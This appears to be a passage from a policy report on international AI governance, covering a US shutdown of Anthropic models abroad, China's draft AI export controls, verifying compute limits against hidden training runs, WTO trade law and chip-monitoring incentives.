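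Foreign users had even less recourse. The Dutch government received no warning and confirmed that Europeans had no say and no right of appeal. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs, told parliament that Europe had no model of comparable quality, but assessed the direct damage to competitiveness as low because good alternatives remained and open models were coming close. Other European politicians were more alarmed, and some described the American power as a "kill switch". *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, by two Dutch members of parliament (Klos and Dassen, 2026), argued that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions.

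### China's draft controls

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would also prohibit exports of some methods for designing advanced AI chips. Other technologies would need a licence.

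The American order stopped people from using a service, while the Chinese draft would control the transfer of technology, including installing restricted models on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

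Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public consultation ran until 15 November. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

If the draft becomes law, Beijing will have more control over which open models other countries can use when they lose access to American ones. The United States and China therefore have, or are building, much of the legal framework a certification scheme needs. They use it for their own security, and neither has offered to let an international body decide when to apply it.

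### Hidden training runs

A country could accept inspectors in its known data centres and secretly train a model somewhere else. How easily it could do so depends on the limit set on training compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about 33 weeks. With cooling, such a site would draw roughly 14 megawatts, and hundreds of people might know about it. Chip sales records, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers would each have a fair chance of exposing it.

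A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the example threshold in the certification scheme, needs only about 300 such chips for eleven weeks. That is well below the scheme's 1,000-chip threshold for licensing data centres, and below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to oversee. The strictest treaty drafts, which would prohibit training at around this level, would therefore be the hardest to verify. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of advanced chips, which would help most if it started before large numbers of them became hard to trace.

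Intelligence agencies may find a hidden site but refuse to say how they found it. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced this problem after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq in the 1990s. It began accepting intelligence from governments, limited access to a few staff who signed confidentiality agreements, and kept its ability to check what it was told. An AI body could do the same, but only if it employed people who could judge the evidence independently.

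### Trade law

Import bans also have to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, if those rules cover AI, which is debatable. Trager and colleagues think the bans could comply. WTO agreements allow measures necessary to protect life and health, and favour technical rules that follow international standards. To judge whether a ban is necessary, a WTO panel would weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available.

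A government could easily defend the aim of a ban, but it would have more trouble proving that the ban contributes to that aim if people could download the model anyway. A separate WTO exception covers essential security interests, but in 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review a government's use of it.

Favouritism is the greater legal danger. Even a justified restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. If members banned AI from a small uncertified country but exempted the United States because they depended on its models, the small country would have a good case.

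### Dependence on the host countries

That exemption would be tempting because the countries where there is most to verify also control most of what the others want. The European Union can threaten to close a large market, but the United States can withdraw leading models and restrict advanced chips. Nguyen and colleagues warn that allies will hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

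Host countries would have to see some advantage in accepting inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that looser chip export controls could be one. In 2025 the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocked harmless uses as well as military ones. If it could verify what buyers did with the chips, it could relax some of those restrictions and its companies could sell more. China wants looser controls, so it would have a reason to accept monitoring. But this exchange would rely on chip features, taps and sensors that engineers have yet to build or test against someone determined to cheat.
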